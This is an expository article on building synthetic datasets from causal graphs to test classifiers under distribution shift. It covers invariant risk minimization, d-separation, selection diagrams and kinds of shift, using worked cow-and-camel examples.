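# Designing synthetic datasets from causal graphs to test models under distribution shift

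## Background: distribution shift, causal graphs and d-separation

A synthetic dataset for distribution shift is a set of artificial examples that a designer samples from equations so that the training and test data differ in a chosen way. Researchers use these datasets to find out whether a machine-learning model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer wherever the data come from, or on one that merely happened to predict it in the training data. The designer usually starts from a causal graph, a drawing of which variables influence which, and marks where outside conditions act on it. The designer then turns the graph into equations and samples from them once for training and again, with something altered, for testing.

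### What a random split leaves out

A classifier maps an input X, such as a photograph, to a label Y, such as the name of an animal. Training and test examples each come from some joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ and $P_{te}(X,Y)$. When the two differ there is a distribution shift, in the definition of Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the training examples and choose the function f with the smallest average loss,

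$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If the training and test distributions are the same and there is enough data, a model with low average loss in training will also have low average loss on the test data. Under distribution shift, this is no longer guaranteed.

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection at random into a training part and a test part. Both parts then have the same distribution, and any peculiarity of the collection appears in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This shuffling discards information about what stays stable from one writer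 to the next.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on animal pictures from motion-triggered cameras at ten places in the American Southwest. It was wrong on 20.83% of pictures taken at the same places on other days, and on 41.08% of pictures from nine places it had not seen. A random split would have given something like the first figure and no hint of the second. The classifier is long out of date, but the data are still used to test shift between regions, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

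The field's standard example also comes from Beery and colleagues, who sent photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five tags for cows on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can get a low training error by classifying the landscape. ERM cannot prevent this, because the average loss is the same whether the network relies on the animal or the grass.

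Their remedy starts from unshuffled data. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% of those in another. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries, and the small difference is the only sign in the data that it might fail elsewhere. The country is the *environment*, $E$, a variable that indexes the conditions under which the data arose. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) also gives countries as an example, along with successive blocks of time in an economic series. The shape of the animal is the *invariant component* of the picture, $X_{inv}$ (written $X_c$ in some papers), because its relation to the label stays the same across environments. The landscape is the *spurious component*, $X_{sp}$, whose relation to the label changes. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method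 for finding features on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each variable has a *structural equation* that computes it from its parents and its own noise term. Running the equations in order, causes before effects, generates one example.

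Here is the cow problem as a designer might write it, with E standing for the country:

$$X_{inv} \leftarrow \text{cow shape or camel shape, with equal probability}$$
$$Y \leftarrow \text{the name that fits } X_{inv} \text{ with probability } 0.75, \text{ otherwise the other name}$$
$$X_{sp} \leftarrow \text{the landscape typical of } Y \text{ with probability } p_E, \text{ otherwise the other landscape}$$

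The graph is $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp} \leftarrow E$. The arrow from label to landscape is correct in a designed dataset because the program sets the landscape based on the label, though it would look odd in a field study, where farming and climate put the cow on the grass. The labels are deliberately wrong 25% of the time, so that shape is an imperfect clue and the landscape adds information about the label.

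If $p_E = 0.8$ in the first training country and 0.9 in the second, with equally many pictures from each, a rule that predicts from landscape is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, and a rule that predicts from shape is right 75% of the time. When the two clues disagree, the landscape is more often right, so the classifier with the lowest pooled error follows the landscape. Its accuracy on a random held-out split of the pooled data would also be 85%. If $p_E = 0.1$ in the test data, the landscape rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%.

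That last step was an *intervention*, which replaces or alters one or more structural equations and leaves the others unchanged. Interventions make the graph causal rather than just a summary of correlations. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks in Europe, whose numbers predict human birth rates fairly well. Changing the number of storks would not change the birth rate. Likewise, putting a cow on sand does not make it a camel, and the direction of the graph's arrows represents this.

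The graph also splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. In general $P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$, and for the cows

$$P(E, X_{inv}, Y, X_{sp}) = P(E)\,P(X_{inv})\,P(Y \mid X_{inv})\,P(X_{sp} \mid Y, E).$$

The country affects only the last factor. If we had factorized the distribution against the arrows, into the landscape and then the label given the landscape, the same small change would have altered $P(Y \mid X_{sp})$. The probability that a picture with grass is labeled "cow" falls from 0.9 in the second country to 0.1 in the test. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes a "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, which holds that shifts generally change only some of the causal factors. This is a conjecture about real-world data,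 but the designer of a synthetic dataset can choose to make it true.

### Reading independences from the graph

*d-separation* is a rule for determining, from a graph's arrows alone, which variables carry information about which others, and whether that changes once we know the value of a third. It works on paths, which may follow arrows in either direction, and it needs only the three ways a path can pass through a middle node.

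In a **chain**, both arrows point the same way, as in $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$. The path is open, so a cow shape makes grass more likely (65% in the first country). Conditioning on the middle node, $Y$, closes the path. Among pictures labelled "cow", 80% have grass whatever the animal's shape, because the program used only the label to set the landscape.

In a **fork**, the middle node is a common cause, with an arrow to each of the other two nodes. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a version of the cow problem with this structure, in which a single random draw with four outcomes (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on sand, camel on grass) determines both the animal and the landscape. The path from animal to landscape through the draw is open, and conditioning on the draw closes it.

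That version uses the same story as the program above but a different graph. Its label comes from the animal features alone, so every path from label to landscape passes through the animal, and the landscape adds no information about the label once we know the animal. In the program above, an arrow runs straight from label to landscape, so the landscape does add information, and even a learner with unlimited data would use it. To get the learner to use the landscape without that arrow, *Linear unit-tests* multiplies the animal features by 0.01 and leaves the landscape features at full size, which makes the animal hard to learn by gradient descent.

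In a **collider**, by contrast, two arrows meet head to head, as in $Y \rightarrow X_{sp} \leftarrow E$, and the path is closed until we condition on the middle node. Label and country are independent at first, since cows and camels are equally common in both countries. Among pictures with grass, however, the chance of the label "cow" is 80% in the first country and 90% in the second, so label and country are now dependent. Verma and Pearl (2013) give a medical example in *Causal Networks*, where two unrelated causes of a symptom may become related once someone observes the symptom. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider also opens the path. If an archive files pictures by their dominant colour and a researcher takes only the green ones, label and country will be dependent in that sample, even though the researcher did not select on landscape directly.

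A set of variables L closes a path if some node on the path that is not a collider belongs to L, or if the path has a collider that is outside L and has no descendant in L. Two variables are d-separated given L when L closes every path between them. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that checks this in time proportional to the number of arrows, so a designer doesn't have to trace the paths of a large graph by hand.

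The same paper has a device that explains why E is a node in the graph. To find out whether the numbers in one factor matter for a prediction, Geiger and colleagues draw those numbers as an extra parent of that factor's variable and test for d-separation. E is such a parent. The only path between E and the label is $E \rightarrow X_{sp} \leftarrow Y$. Given only the shape, this path is closed at the collider, so $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ is the same in every country. Conditioning on the landscape opens the path, so $P(Y \mid X_{sp})$ varies between countries. The path is also open given both shape and landscape, as it is for any model that uses the whole picture.

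Bühlmann states the general fact behind the first of these answers. If the equation for the label and the distribution of its noise are the same in all environments, then the distribution of the label given its direct causes is also the same, because it depends only on that equation and the noise. He traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The condition would fail if annotators in one country made more mistakes than those in the others.

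### One graph, many datasets

The designer specifies a causal graph and a set of equations. The graph defines a family of distributions, all those that factor along its arrows, and they share a set of independences. The equations select one of these distributions, and the dataset is a sample from it. Yu and colleagues describe synthetic datasets in these terms.

Geiger and colleagues report a theorem that d-separation finds exactly the independences that hold throughout the family. A single member can have additional independences. For example, if $p_E = 0.5$ in every country, landscape is independent of label despite the arrow between them. An open path therefore means that two variables can be dependent, but the equations determine how strong the dependence is.

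The strength of a dependence can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose the graph of the cow problem stays the same, but the training values of $p_E$ change from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.65. Landscape is now right 60% of the time on the pooled data, and shape is still right 75% of the time. When the two disagree, the best classifier on the pooled data follows shape, so it also scores 75% in the test country. ERM therefore fails on the original dataset and passes on the new one, even though both have the same arrows, the same independences and the same test environment. A report that a method "handles" a certain graph covers only the distributions that were sampled, not every distribution with that graph.

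### Why build the data at all

It was hard to tell why the camera-trap classifier's error doubled at new places, because background, lighting and cameras all differed from place to place. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar, which rules out one explanation but leaves several. We also don't know the lowest error a classifier could have reached at those nine places, so we can't tell how much of the 41% error was avoidable.

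In the cow program, the designer knows before training that the stable predictor is the shape rule and that it scores 75% in every country. Even before running the shifted test, the designer can tell that a model scoring 84% on fresh pictures from the training countries must be using the landscape, because shape alone cannot score that high. Knowing the right answer also helps reveal subtler mistakes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM finds an invariant predictor, but selects one that generalizes worse than another available to it. On field data, a researcher would have seen this failure only as a disappointing score.

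The designer can also alter $p_E$ alone, so that any drop in accuracy comes from the landscape, and can choose how far to change it. Lowering it from 0.9 in small steps gives a curve of accuracy against the size of the shift. Training data can be varied in the same way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, deliberately varies the strength of the spurious correlation across training environments, because IRM cannot work if that strength stays constant.

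## Where the environment enters the graph and which shift results

In the cow program the country acts only on the landscape. A designer could just as well let it act on the animals or on the labelling, and a classifier that survives one of these shifts may fail under another. To compare them, start from the graph without a country, $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$, whose distribution has three factors:

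$$P(X_{inv})\,P(Y \mid X_{inv})\,P(X_{sp} \mid Y).$$

In the first country, as before, the label fits the shape 75% of the time and the landscape fits the label 80% of the time. If E has an arrow into only one variable, that variable's factor can differ between environments, while the other two factors stay the same.

### The country acts on the animals

With an arrow $E \rightarrow X_{inv}$, the factor $P(X_{inv})$ changes with the environment. If only 10% of the animals in a second country have a cow's shape, the chance of the label "cow" given a cow's shape is still 0.75, because conditioning on the shape blocks the chain $E \rightarrow X_{inv} \rightarrow Y$. This is **covariate shift**, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not. In the terms of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), it is a soft intervention on the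 causes of the input, meaning one that alters a mechanism without cutting any arrows. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives the example of X-rays from several hospitals, one of which more women visit than the others.

The shift affects a predictor that sees only the landscape, because conditioning on the landscape alone does not block the path from the environment to the label. The probability of "cow" given grass falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The landscape rule is still right 80% of the time, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change. A classifier that uses both shape and landscape is unaffected, and the probability of "cow" given a cow's shape on grass is 0.92 in both countries. Using the landscape is not a fault under this shift, because the information it adds to the shape holds in every environment.

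Covariate shift can still hurt a model. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn that training on finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere. Accuracy can also change even when the model's rule stays the same. If the shape rule were right on 95% of cow shapes and 75% of camel shapes, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 77% in the second country because cows are rarer there.

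### The country acts on the label

With $E \rightarrow Y$, the factor $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ changes, while $P(X_{inv})$ and $P(X_{sp} \mid Y)$ stay fixed. This is **concept shift**. Conditioning on other variables cannot block the direct arrow from $E$ to the label.

If the annotators in the second country follow another convention, so that the label fits the shape only 25% of the time, the shape rule's accuracy falls from 75% to 25%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions this case, in which $1-p$ replaces each probability $p$ of a binary label, and describes the two tasks as directly at odds. The landscape rule is now the one that keeps its accuracy, at 80%, because the program sets the landscape from the label, whatever convention produced it.

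That rescue depends on the numbers. If the annotators in the second country treat camels as before but label 75% of the cows "camel", the chance of the label "cow" given a cow's shape falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and given grass it falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Neither clue then has a stable link to the label, alone or combined with the other. A tester can sample such data, but it contains no stable predictor for a model to find. Most designs therefore leave this arrow out. Kaur and colleagues, for example, keep the distribution of the label given its causes fixed across all environments.

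### The country acts on the landscape

With $E \rightarrow X_{sp}$, the factor $P(X_{sp} \mid Y)$ changes and the other two stay fixed. When the landscapes are the same and only their link to the label differs, this is **correlation shift**, as in the original cow program. A predictor that uses only the shape is unaffected. The following probabilities of the label "cow" show what happens when the predictor also uses the landscape.

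| Landscape fits label | Given cow shape | Given cow shape and grass | Given cow shape and sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 90% (training) | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 10% (test) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Adding another informative feature can only improve the best possible predictor within one country, but it can make it much worse across countries. The first column is constant, while the other two change with the country because adding the landscape opens the collider $E \rightarrow X_{sp} \leftarrow Y$. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) combines features that cause the label with features that the label causes (effect features). It uses the same argument to show that covariate shift requires the environment to have no arrow into the effect features.

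The result also depends on what the landscape's equation takes as input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, write out two versions, which in the present notation are

$$X_{sp} := f(Y, E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_{sp} := f(X_{inv}, E).$$

The cow program generates the landscape with $f(Y,E)$. If it used $f(X_{inv},E)$ instead, the landscape would add no information about the label once we know the shape, as in the fork version of the cow problem. Every entry in the table would then be 0.75, though the landscape on its own would still be an unstable clue. Kaur and colleagues also allow attributes that share a cause with the label or become associated with it through selection.

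The names of these shifts cause some confusion. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for classifying networks such as molecules, colours its digits so that the link between colour and label differs between splits, and calls the result concept shift. This fits the usual definition, because the distribution of the label given the *whole* input changes, as the table shows. It also changes under $E \rightarrow Y$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* separates "mechanistic" classifications, which go by the factor of $P(X,Y)$ that changed, from causal ones. The causal distinction matters to a designer because a stable predictor still exists after a change to the landscape. Here, "concept shift" means only a change to the label's own mechanism.

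### When the label causes the feature

So far the shape has been a cause of the label, but in many recognition tasks the causal arrow arguably points the other way. In Schölkopf and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the movements that produce the image. They call predicting causes from effects *anticausal*. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) looks back on this work and notes that many classifiers seemed to be solving anticausal problems.

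*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) sets the equations for the two directions side by side. With N for independent noise, they are

$$\text{causal:}\quad X_{inv} := N_X,\quad Y := f(X_{inv}, N_Y)$$
$$\text{anticausal:}\quad Y := N_Y,\quad X_{inv} := f(Y, N_X).$$

Suppose a binary feature agrees with a binary label 80% of the time, and both values of each are equally common. Either pair of equations can produce this distribution, so no amount of data from one environment can show which pair generated it. The two causal directions produce different shifts when the environment acts on the variable at the start of the arrow.

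In the causal program, let $P(X_{inv}=1)$ fall from 0.5 to 0.1. This is covariate shift, and $P(Y=1 \mid X_{inv}=1)$ remains 0.80. In the anticausal program, let $P(Y=1)$ fall from 0.5 to 0.1 instead. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_{inv}=1) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

This is **label shift**, or prior probability shift. A model that learned the probability 0.80 is now badly overconfident, even though it used only $X_{inv}$. Using $X_{inv}$ as the prediction is still correct 80% of the time, but always predicting 0 is correct 90% of the time.

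In the anticausal graph, $P(X_{inv} \mid Y)$ stays fixed across environments because conditioning on the label blocks the path $E \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_{inv}$, making the feature independent of the environment given the label. "Invariant" therefore refers to $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ in a causal graph and $P(X_{inv} \mid Y)$ in an anticausal one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each class is, likewise pairs the factorization $P(Y \mid X)P(X)$ with causal problems and $P(X \mid Y)P(Y)$ with anticausal ones.

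Label shift is at least easy to repair. If P and P′ are the distributions before and after the shift, Schölkopf and colleagues compute the new predictor from the old mechanism and the new label frequencies:

$$P'(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_{y} P(X \mid Y=y)\,P'(Y=y)}.$$

This repair needs an estimate of how common each label is now, but no newly labelled pictures. If the environment acts on the feature instead, for example because the new writers are children, then $P(X_{inv} \mid Y)$ changes and the repair fails.

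The right causal direction between image and label can depend on what the label records. Schölkopf and colleagues treat a digit's label as the writer's intention, which comes before the image. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph in which a fixed rule assigns the label from features of the image, and applies it to digits too. Both readings seem defensible. If the environment changes only the colour of the digits, they also lead to the same predictions, because both graphs imply the same independences. A designer who wants to vary label frequencies has to choose between them.

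The causal direction affects whether unlabelled data can help a learner, which researchers can check on field data. If X causes Y and the mechanism is independent of its input, the distribution of X contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so extra unlabelled inputs should not help, though they may if Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on published results for 31 regression datasets, of which they classified seven as anticausal (Y causes X) and nine as causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can give for seven datasets) and made no significant difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). They classified the datasets by their own judgement, though before the analysis, and a null result on nine datasets is weak evidence of no effect.

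### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formally define the practice of drawing arrows out of E. Their **selection diagram** represents two populations whose structural equations share one causal graph. For each variable whose equation or noise distribution *might* differ between the populations, the diagram includes a node S with an arrow into that variable. Omitting an S-node is a much stronger claim than adding one, because it means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. If every variable has an S-node, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

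Their main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has an S-node on age and none on the outcome, so the effect within each age group carries over, and it is enough to reweight those effects by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here z is age, the star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the treatment.

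Now suppose that neither study recorded age, only proficiency in the language, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the S-node belongs on proficiency, and the Los Angeles result applies to New York without correction. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the S-node belongs on age, and the result may need correcting. The recorded data fit both explanations. Someone working with field data therefore has to argue for where the S-nodes go, but the designer of a synthetic dataset chooses their positions.

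A predictor involves no treatment, so checking d-separation alone is enough, as it was for E. If the features d-separate every S-node from the label, $P(Y \mid \text{features})$ stays the same across environments. A designer can check this before sampling any data.

Schölkopf and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the idea. Conditional independences, they argued, cannot express every kind of invariance, since a function may stay the same while its noise changes. A toy problem that Yu and colleagues take from the original work on IRM shows why this matters:

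$$X_{inv} \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, E^2),\quad Y \leftarrow X_{inv} + \text{Gaussian}(0, E^2),\quad X_{sp} \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1).$$

E changes the spread of the label's noise, so the selection diagram has an S-node on the label and d-separation does not guarantee a stable predictor. Regressing Y on $X_{inv}$ still gives a slope of 1 in every environment, so the average prediction is stable, but the size of the errors grows with E. Regressing Y on $X_{sp}$ gives a slope of $2E^2/(2E^2+1)$, which is 0.67 for $E=1$ and 0.89 for $E=2$, even though E has no arrow into $X_{sp}$.

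*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses separate marks for three kinds of shift: an arbitrary change in a variable's distribution given its parents; a mean shift, which changes only the intercept of a linear equation; and an edge-strength shift, which changes the effect of a single parent.

### New values and changed links

The arrow $E \rightarrow X_{sp}$ covers two situations. In the test country, cows may stand on sand, which the model saw behind camels, or on snow, which it never saw. Ye and colleagues call the first case **correlation shift** and the second, where new feature values appear, **diversity shift**. In Kaur and colleagues' example with digits, rotating them to new angles gives diversity shift, and changing how often a colour goes with a class gives correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction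 and describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

Ye and colleagues also measure the two. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and let z range over the values of features that do not cause the label. They put z in the set $\mathcal{S}$ if it occurs in only one of the two distributions and in $\mathcal{T}$ if it occurs in both. Then

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$
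$$D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. The definitions assume that each label is as common in training as in testing, and that the labelling rule is the same in both.

For the cow program, sums replace the integrals. The landscape matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test country's data. Grass and sand occur in both, so $D_{div}=0$. Each landscape contributes $0.5 \times (0.75+0.75) = 0.75$ to the sum, and half the total gives $D_{cor}=0.75$, the difference between 0.85 and 0.10. If every test picture showed snow, $D_{div}$ would be 1 and $D_{cor}$ would be 0. A value missing from one distribution cannot count towards correlation shift, so a larger $D_{div}$ limits how large $D_{cor}$ can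 be.

Photographs don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict a picture's environment from the picture and its label, which forces it to extract whatever differs between environments. They then estimate the density of the extracted features in each environment and apply the formulas. They checked this method on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits in which colour is the spurious component. They set the link between colour and class to 0.1 in training and to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in testing, and got correlation shifts of 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0. If those settings are the probabilities that colour and class agree, the definition gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates tend to be low but are in the right order. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06.

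Most of the measured datasets have mainly diversity shift or mainly correlation shift. For four locations from the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, the estimates were 0.92 for diversity shift and 0 for correlation shift. For the standard version of Colored MNIST, they were 0 and 0.55. These estimates are rough. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07, above the maximum the definition allows, with an error bar of 0.80.

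Even with better estimation, the method could not distinguish an environment that acts on a feature from one that acts on the labelling, because the network picks up any feature whose link to the label differs. ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the photograph collection ImageNet, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49. Altered backgrounds could explain that figure, but a difference in how people labelled the two collections would also raise it. The method assumes there is no such difference.

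Even so, the division helps predict how training methods perform. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen specialized methods with ERM on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift, and none did better than ERM on both groups. IRM reached 60.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, a correlation-shift dataset, against 29.9% for ERM, but averaged 70.3% against 70.5% on the diversity-shift datasets. The Colored MNIST figures are somewhat generous because Ye and colleagues selected models using data from the test distribution.

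The table gives the result of each arrow out of E when the others are absent.

| Graph and arrow | Factor that changes | Shift | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y$, with $E \rightarrow X_{inv}$ | $P(X_{inv})$ | Covariate shift | Errors where training inputs were sparse; probabilities from $X_{sp}$ alone are wrong |
| $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y$, with $E \rightarrow Y$ | $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ | Concept shift | Predictors on $X_{inv}$ fail; a stable predictor need not exist |
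| $Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$, with $E \rightarrow X_{sp}$, same values | $P(X_{sp} \mid Y)$ | Correlation shift | Predictors that use $X_{sp}$ fail, even alongside $X_{inv}$ |
| $Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$, with $E \rightarrow X_{sp}$, new values | $P(X_{sp} \mid Y)$ | Diversity shift | Predictors that use $X_{sp}$ meet values with no training examples |
| $Y \rightarrow X_{inv}$, with $E \rightarrow Y$ | $P(Y)$ | Label shift | Probabilities are wrong even from $X_{inv}$; Bayes' rule repairs them |
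| $Y \rightarrow X_{inv}$, with $E \rightarrow X_{inv}$ | $P(X_{inv} \mid Y)$ | No single agreed name | Predictors on $X_{inv}$ fail, and new label frequencies do not repair them |

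## How an attribute becomes tied to the label, and which independences follow

In the cow program, the landscape correlates with the label because the program chooses the landscape based on the label. The same correlation could arise without an arrow from label to landscape. A third factor, missing from the data, might influence both, or the designer might draw landscapes at random and discard most of the rows in which landscape and label disagree. How the correlation arose matters for training even if it is the same in each dataset, because it determines which independences the invariant component satisfies, and several training methods force a model's features to satisfy one of these independences.

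### Four relations

Kaur and colleagues cover these cases with a single graph. The landscape becomes an *attribute*, A, a named variable that affects the input but does not cause the label. Part of the graph is the same in every case:

$$E \rightarrow A \rightarrow X \leftarrow X_{inv} \rightarrow Y$$

X is the whole picture, which the animal and the landscape produce together. The remaining connection, between A and Y, has four possibilities.

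- **Independent:** nothing connects them. The environment changes how common each value of A is, as when a second photographer prefers another camera angle.
- **Causal:** the label causes the attribute, $Y \rightarrow A$, as in the cow program.
- **Confounded:** a hidden common cause influences both, $Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow A$.
- **Selected:** label and attribute both influence whether a row enters the dataset, $Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow A$, and the dataset holds only the rows with $S=1$.

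Kaur and colleagues also sort existing datasets this way. In a collection of sentence pairs, where annotators wrote a second sentence to contradict the first, negation words are a causal attribute because the label they had to produce led them to write "not". In a collection of satellite images, the year is independent of the type of land use. Kaur and colleagues call the region confounded with land use, because some regions are easier to collect images from and go with certain land uses. Others might call that selection, but Kaur and colleagues rule it out because nobody chose images by label. This is a judgement about how people gathered the data.

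Deciding whether an attribute's relation to the label is causal, confounded or selected requires judgement, because the data don't determine the answer. A statistical test can show whether the attribute and the label are independent. If they aren't, any of the three relations could have produced the same training distribution, and data from several environments do not help distinguish them. $X_{inv}$ is hidden inside the image, so nobody can check its independences directly.

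### Tracing the paths

Whether $X_{inv}$ is independent of A, with or without conditioning on the label, depends only on the paths through the label. The path $X_{inv} \rightarrow X \leftarrow A$ also exists in all four graphs, but it is closed at X unless we condition on the picture.

With an independent attribute there is no such path, so $X_{inv}$ and A are independent with or without conditioning on Y.

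For a causal attribute, the path is the chain $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow A$ from the cow program. This path is open until we condition on the label $Y$.

With a confounded attribute the path is $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow A$. The label is now a collider, so the path is closed at first and conditioning on the label opens it. For a small example, let $X_{inv}$ and C be fair coins, let Y be 1 if at least one of them is 1, and let $A = C$. The attribute predicts the label: Y is always 1 when $A=1$ and is 1 half the time when $A=0$. It has no relation to $X_{inv}$, which is 1 half the time in both cases. Now keep only the rows with $Y=1$. Three equally likely combinations of $(X_{inv}, C)$ remain, namely (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so

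$$P(X_{inv}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) = 0.5, \qquad P(X_{inv}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = 1.$$

If the hidden cause did not produce the label, $X_{inv}$ must have.

With a selected attribute, the path is $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow A$. Every row in the dataset has $S=1$, so we have conditioned on the collider S and the path is open. Conditioning on the label Y closes it again, because Y is the middle of the chain $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S$. Suppose $X_{inv}$ is a fair coin, Y copies it with 25% flips, and A is 1 with probability 0.8 regardless of the label. The designer keeps a row with probability 0.9 if $A=Y$ and 0.1 otherwise. Before selection, $X_{inv}$ is 1 in half of the rows for either value of A. After selection, it is 1 in 70% of the rows with $A=1$ and 30% of those with $A=0$. Among the selected rows with $Y=1$, $X_{inv}$ is 1 in 75% for either value of A.

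| Relation of A to Y | $X_{inv}$ independent of A? | Given Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | yes |
| Causal | no | yes |
| Confounded | yes | no |
| Selected | no | yes |

The selected example has a further difficulty. The designer keeps a row with $Y=1$ with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and a row with $Y=0$ with probability 0.26. The selection therefore changes the relation between $X_{inv}$ and the label:

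$$P(Y=1 \mid X_{inv}=1, S=1) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.74}{0.75 \times 0.74 + 0.25 \times 0.26} \approx 0.90.$$

Before the selection, this probability was 0.75. It drops to 0.51 if the test environment makes $A=1$ rare, with probability 0.2, and keeps rows by the same rule. Guessing that $Y$ equals $X_{inv}$ is right 75% of the time in both environments, so accuracy does not reveal the change, but any loss that scores probabilities will. The path $E \rightarrow A \rightarrow S \leftarrow Y$ is open because every row has $S=1$, and conditioning on $X_{inv}$ does not close it.

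The theory of Kaur and colleagues covers only environments in which $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ stays the same, and the selected case needs that restriction. A designer can meet it by choosing probabilities so that selection keeps the same fraction of examples with each label. With $P(A=1)=0.5$ in every environment, selection keeps half the examples with each label, and $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ returns to 0.75. In a confounded design, the environment may change how A depends on C, but if it changes how common C is, the path $E \rightarrow C \rightarrow Y$ is open and $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ can change.

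### When the environment is linked to the invariant component

So far E has had no connection to $X_{inv}$. Suppose instead that 90% of the animals in one country are cows and 80% of its pictures show grass, while in another country the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each country, the landscape is independent of the animal. If we pool equally many pictures from each country, 74% of the pictures with grass show a cow, against 26% of those with sand. Shape and landscape are therefore dependent in the pooled data, even though the attribute is of the independent kind.

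Conditioning on the environment E closes the open path from $X_{inv}$ through E to A. Kaur and colleagues show that, when E and $X_{inv}$ are correlated, only the constraints that condition on E remain valid: $X_{inv}$ is independent of A given E for independent and confounded attributes, and given both Y and E for causal and selected ones. The same constraints hold whether the correlation comes from a cause, a confounder or selection. They recommend using the constraints with E when it is unknown whether the correlation exists, since those hold either way. The drawback is that each comparison uses only the examples from one environment.

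### Why no single constraint suits every dataset

The main theorem of Kaur and colleagues follows from the table of relations. With one attribute, there are two candidate constraints on $X_{inv}$ and A. Unconditional independence fails for causal and selected attributes, and independence given the label fails for confounded ones. So no single constraint is valid for all four relations, even when we also condition on E.

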